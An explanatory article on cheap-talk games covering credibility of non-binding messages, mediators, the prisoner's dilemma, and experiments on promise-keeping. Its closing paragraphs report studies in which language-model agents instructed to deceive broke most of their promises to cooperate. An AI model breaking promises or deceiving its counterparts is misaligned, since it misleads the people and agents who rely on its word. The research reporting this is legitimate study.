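# Cheap-talk games: what non-binding talk before play can and cannot achieve when messages are authenticated and arrive intact

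## What a cheap-talk game is and what authenticated messages guarantee

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that binds no one and does not enter the payoffs of the game. For example, a job applicant might describe her ability to an employer, or two friends might agree on a restaurant before driving there in separate cars. Neither conversation changes the available actions or their payoffs, so it can affect the outcome only if a listener comes to believe something new and acts on it.

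Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think two camps of economists are wrong about what such words can achieve. One camp sees no reason to tell the truth when talk is free, and the other assumes that people who can talk will reach an efficient equilibrium. Thomas Schelling had already noted in 1960 that talk has different effects between people with common interests and people with opposed ones. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, slides for an MIT course, thinking about the cases in between led Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to their 1982 model, now the canonical one.

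### The underlying game and the talk before it

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and for each a utility function that assigns a number to every combination of actions (an action profile). The players choose simultaneously, and they may randomise. A profile of strategies $(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)$ is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy alone:

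$$u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}) \ge u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i'$, where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else.

A Bayesian game adds private information. Chance draws a type for each player from a distribution $q$ that everybody knows, each player sees only their own type, and payoffs may depend on the types as well as the actions. A strategy specifies what the player does for each type they might have. Nash equilibrium is defined as before, with expected payoffs in place of certain ones.

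Geffner and Halpern (2023), in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, add a cheap-talk extension $\Gamma_{CT}$ to an underlying game $\Gamma$ of either kind. Players communicate in synchronous rounds. In each round, a player may compute something privately, such as the result of a coin toss, and may send messages to any of the others. Every message arrives before the next round begins, so a recipient who gets nothing from another player knows that player sent nothing. Everyone knows when the talking ends, and at that point the players move simultaneously in $\Gamma$, with at most one action each. The utility functions of $\Gamma$ determine the payoffs from those actions and do not depend on the messages.

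A strategy in $\Gamma_{CT}$ is complicated because it must specify a next step for every history of messages a player might have seen. To compare the extension with the underlying game, Geffner and Halpern look only at what the players end up doing. In a normal-form game, the outcome of a strategy profile is a probability distribution over action profiles. In a Bayesian game, it is one such distribution for each combination of types.

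In their example, two players each hold a private bit, 0 or 1. Each chooses an action, also 0 or 1, and gets a payoff of 1 if that action equals the product of the two bits and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bits are independent and each value is equally likely. Without talk, a player with a 0 knows that the product is 0 and plays 0. A player with a 1 knows only that the product equals the other player's bit, and guesses right half the time. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 3/4. In the extension, the players send each other their bits in the first round, then both play the product, and each gets 1 for certain. No pair of strategies in the underlying game can produce that outcome, because each player has to choose knowing only her own bit.

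This is an equilibrium because both players already get the most the game can pay. Player 1 neither gains nor loses by lying about her bit, though, because her payoff depends on the two bits and her own action, not on player 2's action. If both players instead got 1 only when both actions equaled the product, lying could hurt the liar. A player with a 1 who claimed to hold a 0 would lead a partner who also held a 1 to play 0, and both would get nothing.

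### What the recipient of a message knows

Geffner and Halpern assume that messages are authenticated, so recipients know who sent them, and that nothing alters them on the way. These two guarantees are easy to confuse with four others.

| Property | What it would give the recipient | Part of the standard model? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Certainty about who sent the message | Yes |
| Integrity | The message exactly as the sender wrote it | Yes |
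| Privacy | Assurance that no third player can read it | Only where stated |
| Provability | A way to show third parties who wrote it | No; this takes signed messages |
| Truth | Assurance that the content is correct | Never |
| Commitment | Assurance that the sender will do as announced | Never |

Suppose that in the bit game player 1 holds a 0 and sends "my bit is 1". Player 2 knows for certain that player 1 sent exactly these words, but nothing in the channel reveals that they are false. If player 1 had announced an action instead, she would still be free to take the other one. Farrell and Rabin describe cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Talk can be nonverifiable even with perfect authentication, because the recipient can be sure who made a claim and still be unable to check it.

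Provability matters once there are three players. If player 2 tells player 3 what player 1 said, player 3 can be sure that the report comes from player 2, but not that it is accurate. Privacy also matters, because a public announcement and a private message to one player can have different effects even when the words are the same.

The whole analysis of credibility depends on authentication. In Farrell and Rabin's account, a sensible listener starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" The listener cannot answer without knowing who "she" is. When outsiders can forge or alter messages, the listener must also weigh the forger's motives, and talk can achieve much less.

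Three neighbouring theories each change one feature of this set-up, as Wolitzky explains. In costly signalling, the message itself affects the payoffs, as when an able worker acquires an education that a less able one would not find worth acquiring. With verifiable evidence, the messages a sender can send depend on the facts, so some lies are impossible. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a disclosure rule, which fixes what she will report for each thing she may learn. A cheap talker has none of these aids, and the listener cannot commit to a way of responding.

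### The least and the most that talk can change

Two general results fix the range of what talk can do, whatever the game.

Adding talk to a game can create new equilibria, but it cannot by itself remove any existing ones, even bad ones. Let $\sigma$ be any Nash equilibrium of the underlying game $\Gamma$. In $\Gamma_{CT}$, suppose every player sends messages unrelated to their type or intended action, ignores everything they hear, and then plays their part of $\sigma$. Player $i$'s messages don't affect what the others do, and the others' messages don't help $i$ predict their types or actions. Player $i$ therefore faces the same choice as in $\Gamma$, where $\sigma_i$ is already a best response, so no deviation is profitable.

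The upper bound involves a mediator, a trusted outsider who communicates with each player in private and has no stake in the game. In a game without types, the mediator draws an action profile from a distribution $p$ that everybody knows and tells each player their own part of it and nothing else. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player then wants to follow the advice. Formally, for every action $a_i$ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative $a_i'$,

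$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i}\mid a_i)\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i}\mid a_i)\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

A traffic light is a familiar approximation of a correlated equilibrium. A driver who sees green infers that the cross traffic sees red and so wants to go. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the advice to one player reveals nothing about the advice to the others.

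With types, the players first report them to the mediator, who then draws the action profile from a distribution $\mu(\cdot\mid t)$ that depends on the reported types $t$. A player can now cheat in two ways and can combine them, by reporting $t_i'$ in place of the true $t_i$ and then answering each recommendation $a_i$ with some other action $\varphi(a_i)$. The rule $\mu$ is a communication equilibrium if no such combination pays:

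$$\sum_{t_{-i}} q(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_a \mu(a\mid t_i,t_{-i})\,u_i(t,a) \;\ge\; \sum_{t_{-i}} q(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_a \mu(a\mid t_i',t_{-i})\,u_i\big(t,\varphi(a_i),a_{-i}\big).$$

Here $t$ on both sides is the true profile of types. Each player must do at least as well by being honest and obedient as by lying, disobeying, or doing both.

A mediator can simulate the conversation in any equilibrium of the cheap-talk extension. The players report their types to the mediator, who uses their equilibrium strategies for those types to work out each round's messages and then each player's action, randomizing where the strategies require it. The mediator tells each player only that player's own action. If all players report honestly and obey, the outcome is the one the conversation would have produced.

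Suppose some player could profit here by reporting $t'$ and playing $\varphi(a)$ whenever the advice was $a$. That player could have done the same in the real conversation by talking throughout as type $t'$ would, working out the action $a$ that type $t'$ would have taken at the end, and playing $\varphi(a)$ instead. The others would have heard the same messages and behaved the same way, so the deviation would have been profitable there too. But the conversation was an equilibrium, so no such deviation exists, and every outcome of talk is therefore a communication equilibrium. In a game without types, players have nothing to report, so only the obedience condition remains and the outcome is a correlated equilibrium.

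Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, state the same bound for any communication protocol. Geffner and Halpern also show that the outcomes a mediator can reach are exactly those of the correlated or communication equilibria.

Conversation can achieve less than mediation because players learn too much from it. A mediator's advice to a player contains only an action, but in a conversation she also hears everything the others say to her, which may give her a reason to choose a different action. Farrell and Rabin also note that a mediator can promise to release one player's information only if the other player's type makes it useful, which is hard to arrange in ordinary talk. Large enough groups can avoid the problem by using protocols that replace the mediator, but two players often cannot.

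Dai and Merotto study a case where the distance between the bounds depends on what the players don't know. Several firms with private information sell similar products and compete by setting prices. Suppose first that each firm knows only its own production cost. Rivals who learn that a firm has high costs expect it to charge a high price, and raise their own prices in response. A low-cost firm has a wide markup and would profit most from higher rival prices, so it would want to pass for a high-cost one. Dai and Merotto prove that not even a mediator can overcome this, whatever the distribution of costs, so the bounds coincide and talk has no effect on the outcome.

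If each firm instead has private information about the demand for its own product, a mediator can sometimes help. The mediator asks each firm whether its demand is below some cutoff and, when all of them answer yes, sometimes reveals that fact. A firm that reports low demand learns something useful about its rivals but faces lower rival prices, on average, than if it had reported high demand and learned nothing. A firm with low demand accepts this trade-off only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Public announcements cannot reward honesty with information in this way, because a firm hears its rivals' announcements whatever it says itself. As long as equilibrium prices exceed the common part of the firms' production cost, public talk in this market is always uninformative, even where a mediator would succeed.

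### When a statement deserves belief

The bounds don't determine which statements a listener should believe. Farrell and Rabin examine that question using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, the Rayco Corporation. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two are equally likely and has a demanding and an undemanding job to fill. In each cell below, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

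| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally would find the undemanding job boring if her ability is high and the demanding one stressful if it is low. Without talk, Rayco expects a payoff of 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one, so it always offers the undemanding one, and Sally's expected payoff is 0.5. If she states her ability and Rayco believes her, Rayco's expected payoff rises to 2 and hers to 1.5. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would get her the wrong job.

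Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Sally's statements "my ability is high" and "my ability is low" are both self-signalling. They are credible because what she wants Rayco to believe correlates with the truth, not because of her character.

A single change to the table destroys that correlation. Suppose the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job while Rayco still gets 0. She now wants Rayco to think she is able, whether or not she is. If some messages made the demanding job more likely than others, both types of Sally would choose a message with the best odds, so all the messages actually in use must give the same odds. Those odds must be zero, because Rayco prefers the demanding job only if it thinks high ability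 is at least three times as likely as low. It started at fifty-fifty, so it cannot believe that after every message. Sally therefore always gets the undemanding job. Rayco and the able Sally would both be better off if she could prove what she says.

These examples are the extremes. Wolitzky notes that when the players have identical interests, an equilibrium that reveals everything always exists. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as no talk. Between these extremes, a speaker with a moderate bias can often still convey coarse information.

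A further test applies when people talk about what they intend to do. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to dine together but are leaving in separate cars. Three of the four eateries in town are equally good, and each of them gets 3 if they meet at one of these. Each gets 1 if they meet at the fourth, by the railway station. If they miss each other, anyone at a good eatery gets 0 and anyone at the station eatery gets −2. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2."

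The statement is self-signalling, because if Susan were heading anywhere else, she would not want Roberto to go to Eatery 2. It is also self-committing, because if she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him at Eatery 2 and so wants to go there herself. A statement is self-committing when the announced action and the listener's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. The self-committing test does not apply to Sally, who cannot choose her ability after talking about it. Farrell and Rabin regard a statement that passes both tests as highly credible. Theorists disagree about how far to trust a statement of intent that passes only one.

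### Babbling, and the case for a shared language

Even in equilibrium, a listener may ignore credible statements. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever Sally says in the first version of her problem, where honesty is in her interest. Sally then loses nothing by saying things unrelated to her ability, and if she does, Rayco is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is an example of the lower bound, and it exists in every cheap-talk game, however closely the players' interests agree.

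Part of the problem is that cheap-talk messages have no built-in meaning. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and the equilibrium would work as well as long as Rayco knew the code. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) separates this harmless ambiguity from the serious kind. French and Polish speakers describe a white house with different words, *blanche* and *biały*, but this does no harm because they still group the same houses together. Babbling is serious because it changes which job Sally gets.

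The usual tools for discarding implausible equilibria do not help, because they rely on what a listener should infer from a message that is unused in equilibrium. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, explain why this approach fails when messages are free. In any equilibrium with unused messages, the sender can replace one of the messages in use with a random choice between it and all the unused ones. The listener draws the same inference from each of them, so the outcome stays the same and there are no unused messages left for the tools to apply to.

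Farrell and Rabin argue instead that people who share English understand the statement "my ability is high" and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Under this view, called the rich-language assumption, cheap talk can fail because listeners don't believe it, but not because they don't understand it. The babbling equilibrium in Sally's first problem requires Rayco to misunderstand a plain statement that Sally has no motive to fake, and Farrell and Rabin call it absurd.

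People who share a language don't necessarily reveal as much as their incentives allow. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a game about the right to silence. Sally knows which of two tasks is efficient. Rayco can hire her for Job 1, for Job 2, or as a well-paid manager who picks the task herself.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 is efficient | 2, 5 | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |
| Task 2 is efficient | 1, −2 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

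In one equilibrium Sally reveals the efficient task, Rayco hires her to do it, and she gets 2. But if the tasks are equally likely and she tells Rayco nothing, Rayco does best to make her manager, and she gets 3. She stays with the revealing equilibrium only because Rayco treats anything she says, even "I refuse to tell you", as an announcement of one task or the other. The equilibrium is logically consistent, but it depends on Rayco misunderstanding a refusal. Taking messages at their plain meaning therefore rules out full disclosure here, just as it rules out babbling in the first job problem. Wolitzky has a similar doubt about some games in which the sender's wishes do not depend on the facts. The informative equilibria in these games can violate the sender's right to remain silent, yet standard refinements do not eliminate them.

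Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, turned these intuitions into a formal test. A neologism is a message that is unused in the equilibrium but has a clear literal meaning. Farrell assumes that for every set $K$ of types, there is a neologism that means "my type is in $K$". As Lai and Lim state the definition, this neologism is credible if every type in $K$, and no type outside $K$, would do strictly better than in the equilibrium if the listener believed it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

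The test agrees with Farrell and Rabin's judgements in all three of Sally's games:

- When honesty pays, "my ability is high" upsets the babbling equilibrium. An able Sally gains by it (2 instead of 0) and a less able one would lose (0 instead of 1).
- When both types want the demanding job, the same words fail, because a less able Sally would gain by them too (2 instead of 1). Babbling stands.
- In the right-to-silence game, "I am not telling you which task it is" raises Sally's payoff from 2 to 3 whichever task is efficient, and the revealing equilibrium falls.

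The weakness of the test is that sometimes no equilibrium passes it, as Farrell himself pointed out. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, describes one of Farrell's own examples, the "I Can't Tell You" game. The sender is of type 1 or type 2. Type 1 gets 2 if the receiver identifies her correctly, −1 if the receiver takes her for type 2, and 0 if the receiver learns nothing. Type 2 gets 1 when mistaken for type 1, 0 when identified, and 2 when the receiver learns nothing. Babbling is the only equilibrium. Yet "I am type 1" is a credible neologism against it, since type 1 would gain and type 2 would rather the receiver learn nothing. Farrell's test does not account for the next step, in which silence identifies type 2, who then prefers to imitate type 1 (1 instead of 0), so the statement is no longer informative.

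Zeng's alternative compares whole equilibria by checking whether the types who prefer one would lead the other types to follow. It keeps the babbling equilibrium in this game and selects the informative equilibrium where both types want to be known. It does not single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model, but neologism-proofness does worse, since it rejects every equilibrium in the leading version of that model.

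Gordon and colleagues assume less about language. Their players share only an ordering of the messages, from low to high, and everyone knows that higher types never send lower messages and that receivers never answer a higher message with a lower action. In their simplest example there are two equally likely types, two messages and two actions, and both players get 2 if the action matches the type and 0 if it does not. Since strategies that reverse the order are ruled out, a sender who reports truthfully gets 2 if the receiver listens and 1 on average if the receiver ignores her. A sender who always sends the same message gets 1 on average either way. Truthful reporting is therefore never worse and sometimes better, and deleting strategies that can do worse but never better leaves only the informative outcome. The argument needs both the restriction on strategies and the deletion. Without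 the restriction, the receiver might take "low" to mean high, and truthful reporting could yield 0.

Lai and Lim tested in the laboratory whether people reason like this, using two games that differ in one respect. In both, a receiver who learns nothing takes a safe action, a fully revealing equilibrium exists, and the sender expects 30 points if the receiver learns nothing and 20 if the receiver learns the truth. In the first game, both types of sender get 30 from the safe action, so both gain by withholding their type, and a message to that effect is a credible neologism. In the second game, one type gets 50 from the safe action and the other gets 10. The type that gets 10 prefers to be known, so the revealing equilibrium is neologism-proof.

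Over 20 rounds, subjects played fully revealing equilibria more often when these were neologism-proof. When senders deviated from them, they did so in the pattern the theory predicts, and receivers' responses suggested that they understood why. These results support a tendency, in games chosen so that neologism-proofness could distinguish between equilibria. When Lai and Lim replaced the English messages with meaningless symbols, behaviour varied much more from group to group, though most groups still developed their own code. When the experimenters introduced a third symbol partway through the session, it disrupted the code in a smaller share of groups in the game whose revealing equilibrium was neologism-proof.

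## The prisoner's dilemma: promises that no one has reason to keep

Roberto had good reason to believe Susan's "I'm off to Eatery 2" because she would want to go there if he believed her. Farrell and Rabin also describe a joint project between Susan and Roberto where no promise is credible in this way. Each chooses high or low effort, and Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
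|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Low effort is strictly dominant, meaning it gives each player more than high effort would, whatever the other does. But if both choose low effort, they get 6 each, when they would get 7 each if both chose high effort.

Suppose Susan promises high effort and asks Roberto for the same. The promise is not self-committing, because she prefers low effort whether or not she thinks Roberto believes her. It is not self-signalling either, because Roberto's high effort is worth 2 to Susan whatever she does herself (7 instead of 5 if she works hard, 8 instead of 6 if she doesn't). If she thought the promise might get him to work, she would make it whether or not she planned to keep it, so he learns nothing from it. Even if he did believe her, he would do better with low effort.

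A longer conversation does not help. Let $p$ be the probability that Susan gives to Roberto's high effort after everything the two have said. Her expected payoffs are

$$\text{high effort: } 7p+5(1-p)=5+2p, \qquad \text{low effort: } 8p+6(1-p)=6+2p.$$

Low effort is better by exactly 1 for every $p$, so changing $p$ through conversation doesn't change which choice is better. A conditional promise ("I'll work hard if you do") fails too, because the players act simultaneously after talking, and neither can make their effort depend on the other's.

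Textbooks usually keep the two prisoners in separate cells, which suggests that talking could help them. Farrell and Rabin explain this partly by saying that real prisoners might be able to change the game. One could threaten to kill the other for confessing, and perhaps be believed. A credible threat like this changes the payoff from confessing, so it is not cheap talk.

### Games in which no conversation matters

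A mediator could not help Susan and Roberto either. If the mediator advised Susan to put in high effort, she would gain 1 by shirking, whatever she inferred from the advice about Roberto's effort. The same is true for Roberto, so the only correlated equilibrium is the outcome in which both players shirk.

The same reasoning covers every game with a single correlated equilibrium. Talk cannot produce anything outside the set of correlated equilibria, and it cannot remove a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. If the set has only one member, that member is also the Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium of the cheap-talk extension leads to the same distribution of actions as silence. The length of the conversation, the privacy of the channels and the certainty about who sent what make no difference. The result applies, for instance, whenever repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions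 leaves each player with only one.

This argument requires more than a unique Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. Both get 0 if they pick the same number. Otherwise, the player who is one step ahead in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1 gets 2 and the other gets 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks every number with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 1. If a mediator instead draws one of the six mismatched pairs at random and tells each player only their own number, both expect 1.5 from obeying. A player told to pick 1 knows the other is equally likely to have been told 2 or 3, so switching to 2 would give an expected payoff of 0.5 and switching to 3 would give 1. The upper bound on what talk can achieve is therefore higher than the Nash payoff in this game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

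Two-player zero-sum games can have many correlated equilibria, but talk cannot change what the players earn in them. Such a game has a value $v$, defined by

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) \;=\; v \;=\; \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees her at least $v$ on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has one that holds her to at most $v$. Both strategies remain available after any conversation, since a player can always say nothing and ignore what the other says. Player 1 therefore gets exactly $v$ on average in any equilibrium.

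In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins if the two coins show the same face. If her announcement of "heads" made heads more likely, player 2 would play tails and win more than half the time. Any information that helps the listener hurts the speaker by the same amount. The argument requires that there be only two players, because with three, two of them may be able to talk privately and coordinate against the third.

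### What people do when they can talk

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran a prisoner's dilemma with written promises at a university in Barcelona. Eighteen subjects played ten rounds with anonymous, randomly changing partners. In each pair, the sender marked a slip to say which action she intended to play, the receiver read it, and both then chose. Mutual cooperation paid 90 pesetas each and mutual defection 70. A lone defector got 120 and left the partner with 10. (A dollar was worth about 150 pesetas.)

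Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of the 90 pairings, or 79%. The sender then cooperated in only 7 of those 71 pairings, and the receiver in 6. Counting pairings with and without a promise, subjects cooperated in 10% of their choices, and the rate of false promises hardly changed over the ten rounds. Charness included this treatment as a control, because similar slips had worked very well in his stag-hunt treatments and he wanted to know whether people felt bound by what they had written. These subjects evidently did not feel bound. He did not run a prisoner's dilemma without messages, so the experiment cannot show whether cooperation would have been even lower without them.

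However, talk has raised cooperation in most experiments on social dilemmas, the wider family of games in which individual and collective interests conflict. David Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of these experiments and found a significant increase. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found an average increase of about one standard deviation ($d = 1.01$). The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was larger in bigger groups.

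The estimate has since come down. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, examined six decades of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which people decide whether to contribute to something that benefits the whole group. Talk and sanctions raised cooperation more than any other feature they studied, but the average effect of talk over 191 comparisons from 76 studies was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59). A new study's effect would be expected to fall within a much wider range, from −0.69 to 1.62, so in some settings talk may do nothing or even reduce cooperation.

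The form of the talk is a more likely cause of Charness's low figure than severe conflict of interest. His senders could only mark one of two options, and his receivers could not answer. Across studies, cooperation was higher with two-way talk than with one-way talk, and one-way talk had no clear advantage over silence, though the experiments may also differ in other ways. Jin and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, so a low ratio means strong conflict. The ratio is lower in Charness's game (0.18) than in the effort game (1/3), but on average talk helped more where the ratio was lower.

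Both meta-analyses also include experiments in which the same people meet repeatedly, so the average effects they report are not a clean test of a theorem about a single meeting. One-shot experiments are better evidence, and several of them find that talk has strong effects.

### Guilt, or a preference for keeping one's word

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributed roughly 74% of the increase to "type recognition", meaning that subjects used the conversation to judge how cooperative their opponent was and chose accordingly. A player who cared only about money would have no use for this information, since defection pays more whether the opponent cooperates or defects. Type recognition can therefore raise cooperation only among people who want to cooperate with a cooperator.

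Written promises can also work between people who never see each other's faces. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied them in a game played once. Player A can choose Out, which gives each player $5, or In, which leaves the decision to player B. If B then chooses Don't Roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B chooses Roll, B gets $10, and a die roll gives A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. The die can hide B's choice, because an A who gets nothing cannot tell whether B rolled. A selfish B would never roll, whatever she had promised, and an A who foresaw this would choose Out.

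In some sessions, B could first write A a message in her own words. Charness and Dufwenberg expected promises to work through guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expect. Let $\tau$ be B's estimate of the probability that A gives to Roll. B then thinks that A expects $10\tau$ dollars from the partnership. If B's sensitivity to guilt is $\gamma$, cheating is worth $14 - 10\gamma\tau$ to her, and she rolls if

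$$14 - 10\gamma\tau < 10, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma\tau > 0.4.$$

A promise can tip the balance by raising $\tau$. If B thinks that A now counts on her, she would feel worse about cheating.

To test this, the experimenters asked each A to guess what share of the Bs would roll, and each B to guess the average answer of the As who had chosen In. They paid $5 for a guess within five percentage points. Bs who thought that more was expected of them rolled more often. When Bs could send messages, they thought A expected more of them, and they rolled more often. Concern about what the experimenter might think does not explain this, because *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated with a double-blind procedure designed to remove such concerns.

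Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that the beliefs might follow from the behaviour. Someone who means to keep her word, for whatever reason, may assume that others can predict this. In Charness and Dufwenberg's design, a promise and the expectations it creates always occur together, so one cannot tell from the data which of them matters.

Vanberg separated the two by switching partners. In Jena, 192 students in six sessions chatted in pairs, sending two short messages each, before learning which of them would be the dictator. The dictators then faced B's choice, with the same amounts in euros. Before they chose, the computer gave half of them a new recipient. These dictators knew this and could read the new recipient's earlier chat, but recipients did not know whether their partner had changed. Recipients who had received a promise therefore expected as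 much from a stranger as from the person who had made it.

| Dictator | Chose Roll | Average guess about the recipient's expectation of Roll (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised, kept the same recipient | 73% | 0.80 |
| Promised, got a recipient with a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| Did not promise, kept the same recipient | 52% | 0.60 |

Dictators in the middle and top rows had similar beliefs about what their recipients expected, but those in the middle row behaved like people who had promised nothing. This is hard to explain by guilt over disappointed expectations, and Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping their own promises. His tests treat each session as one observation, so they have only six. The gap between 73% and 54% went in the same direction in all six. The difference in beliefs was not significant, which means little with so few observations,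 but a drop from 0.80 to 0.76 could hardly account for a 19-point difference in behaviour.

A taste for promise-keeping does not fully explain the behavior either. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the free-form messages with a ready-made promise that B could send or withhold. It worked little better than no message, although cheating after sending it broke a promise just as plainly as cheating after a free-form one. They read their evidence as mainly supporting guilt aversion, with some support for a cost of lying. The result is also consistent with how poorly the slips worked in Barcelona.

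Vanberg's subjects kept far more promises than Charness's. A dictator who kept her word ran no risk of being cheated in return, whereas Charness's senders had good reason to expect it. The amounts at stake don't explain the difference. Rolling cost a dictator 4 euros in a round that had a one-in-eight chance of counting, or half a euro on average, and cooperating cost Charness's senders between 30 and 60 pesetas, or 20 to 40 US cents.

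### Whether the experiments refute the theorem

The theorem assumes that the payoffs in the table capture everything the players care about and that messages do not change those payoffs. An experimenter controls only the money. The evidence on promises suggests several ways the players' real payoffs might differ from the money, with different consequences for the theory.

Suppose Susan and Roberto each suffer a loss of $c$ from breaking a promise. Once both have promised high effort, shirking gives $8-c$ against a hard-working partner and $6-c$ against another shirker, compared with 7 and 5 for keeping the promise. Both keep it if $c$ is greater than 1. But if Roberto has promised high effort unconditionally, Susan still does best to promise nothing, shirk and collect 8. If each instead says, "I will put in high effort if you promise the same", neither is bound unless both say it. If both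 do, they get 7 each instead of 6. These promises work because they change the payoffs, so they are not cheap talk.

Farrell and Rabin read the experiments differently. They suggest that at moderate stakes the prisoner's dilemma "is really a coordination game", because people want to cooperate if the other player does and not otherwise. This would be true of the effort game if joint hard work gave each player satisfaction worth more than 1, raising the payoff of 7 above 8. The messages would still be cheap talk in the strict sense, but high effort from both would become a second equilibrium, so Susan's promise would be self-committing. The type recognition described by He and colleagues also fits this reading, since it matters only to players with such preferences.

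Guilt aversion lies between these two cases. B's payoff depends on what she thinks A expects, and a message can change that belief. Charness and Dufwenberg note that talk in such a game is cheap only if beliefs are held fixed.

Specific accounts of hidden payoffs can be tested, although theorists could explain away any result by adding such payoffs only after seeing the data. Guilt aversion predicted an effect of switching partners that did not appear, and a fixed aversion to breaking one's word fits badly with the failure of ready-made promises. The experiments don't refute the theorem, because its assumptions do not hold in them. They do count against using it to predict behaviour from the money payoffs alone, especially when people can talk freely in both directions.

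### When the players meet again

Repeating the game changes the analysis even if players care only about their own payoffs. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two firms are the only sellers in a market and choose their output every period. So far each has produced the amount that maximises its immediate profit given the other's output. Then one firm tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine."

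Farrell and Rabin interpret this as a proposal to use trigger strategies. Each firm produces half of what a monopolist would until one cheats by producing more, after which both return to their old output for good. If the firms value future profits enough, this is an equilibrium, and the proposal is self-committing. It would be an equilibrium without the conversation too, but talk may help the firms reach it.

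The effort game shows how much the future must count. Suppose a payoff one round later is worth $\delta$ times as much as one today, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If both players use trigger strategies, working hard forever is at least as good as shirking once and getting 6 from then on when

$$\frac{7}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 8+\frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac12.$$

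The proposal is still not self-signalling. If Susan plans to cheat at once, she gets 8 in the first round if Roberto believes her and 6 if he does not, then 6 in every later round either way. She therefore wants him to accept the proposal whether or not she means it. The same is true of the firms, because a firm profits from one period of restraint by its rival even if the old rivalry then returns. Farrell and Rabin add that the invitation would become self-signalling if punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never colluded. Firms may be able to impose such a punishment by flooding the market, but Roberto cannot impose one on Susan, because low effort guarantees her at least 6.

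Antitrust law does not treat such invitations as harmless, and Farrell and Rabin think experimental evidence and common sense generally support the law. They are not confident that a statement must be self-signalling to help competitors collude.

Two experiments from 2026 let language-model agents talk during a prisoner's dilemma. Both used repeated games, so the one-shot theorem does not apply to them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play ten-round games without telling them the number of rounds. The experiment covered four games and 19,200 pairs, half of which exchanged a one-sentence message before each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages reduced the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds by 45.8 percentage points and made joint cooperation more common. Without messages,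 however, two of the models mostly alternated mechanically between their two actions, even in a game where one action was always better, so some of the improvement may have come from breaking this pattern.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had agents that all ran on Gemma-3-12B play 30-round games without knowing how many rounds there would be. Each intended action had a 10% chance of being reversed, so a defection might be an accident. Among agents told only to maximise their payoff, the probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. These agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, and agents instructed to be benevolent broke none. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84%, which mainly shows that they followed their instructions.

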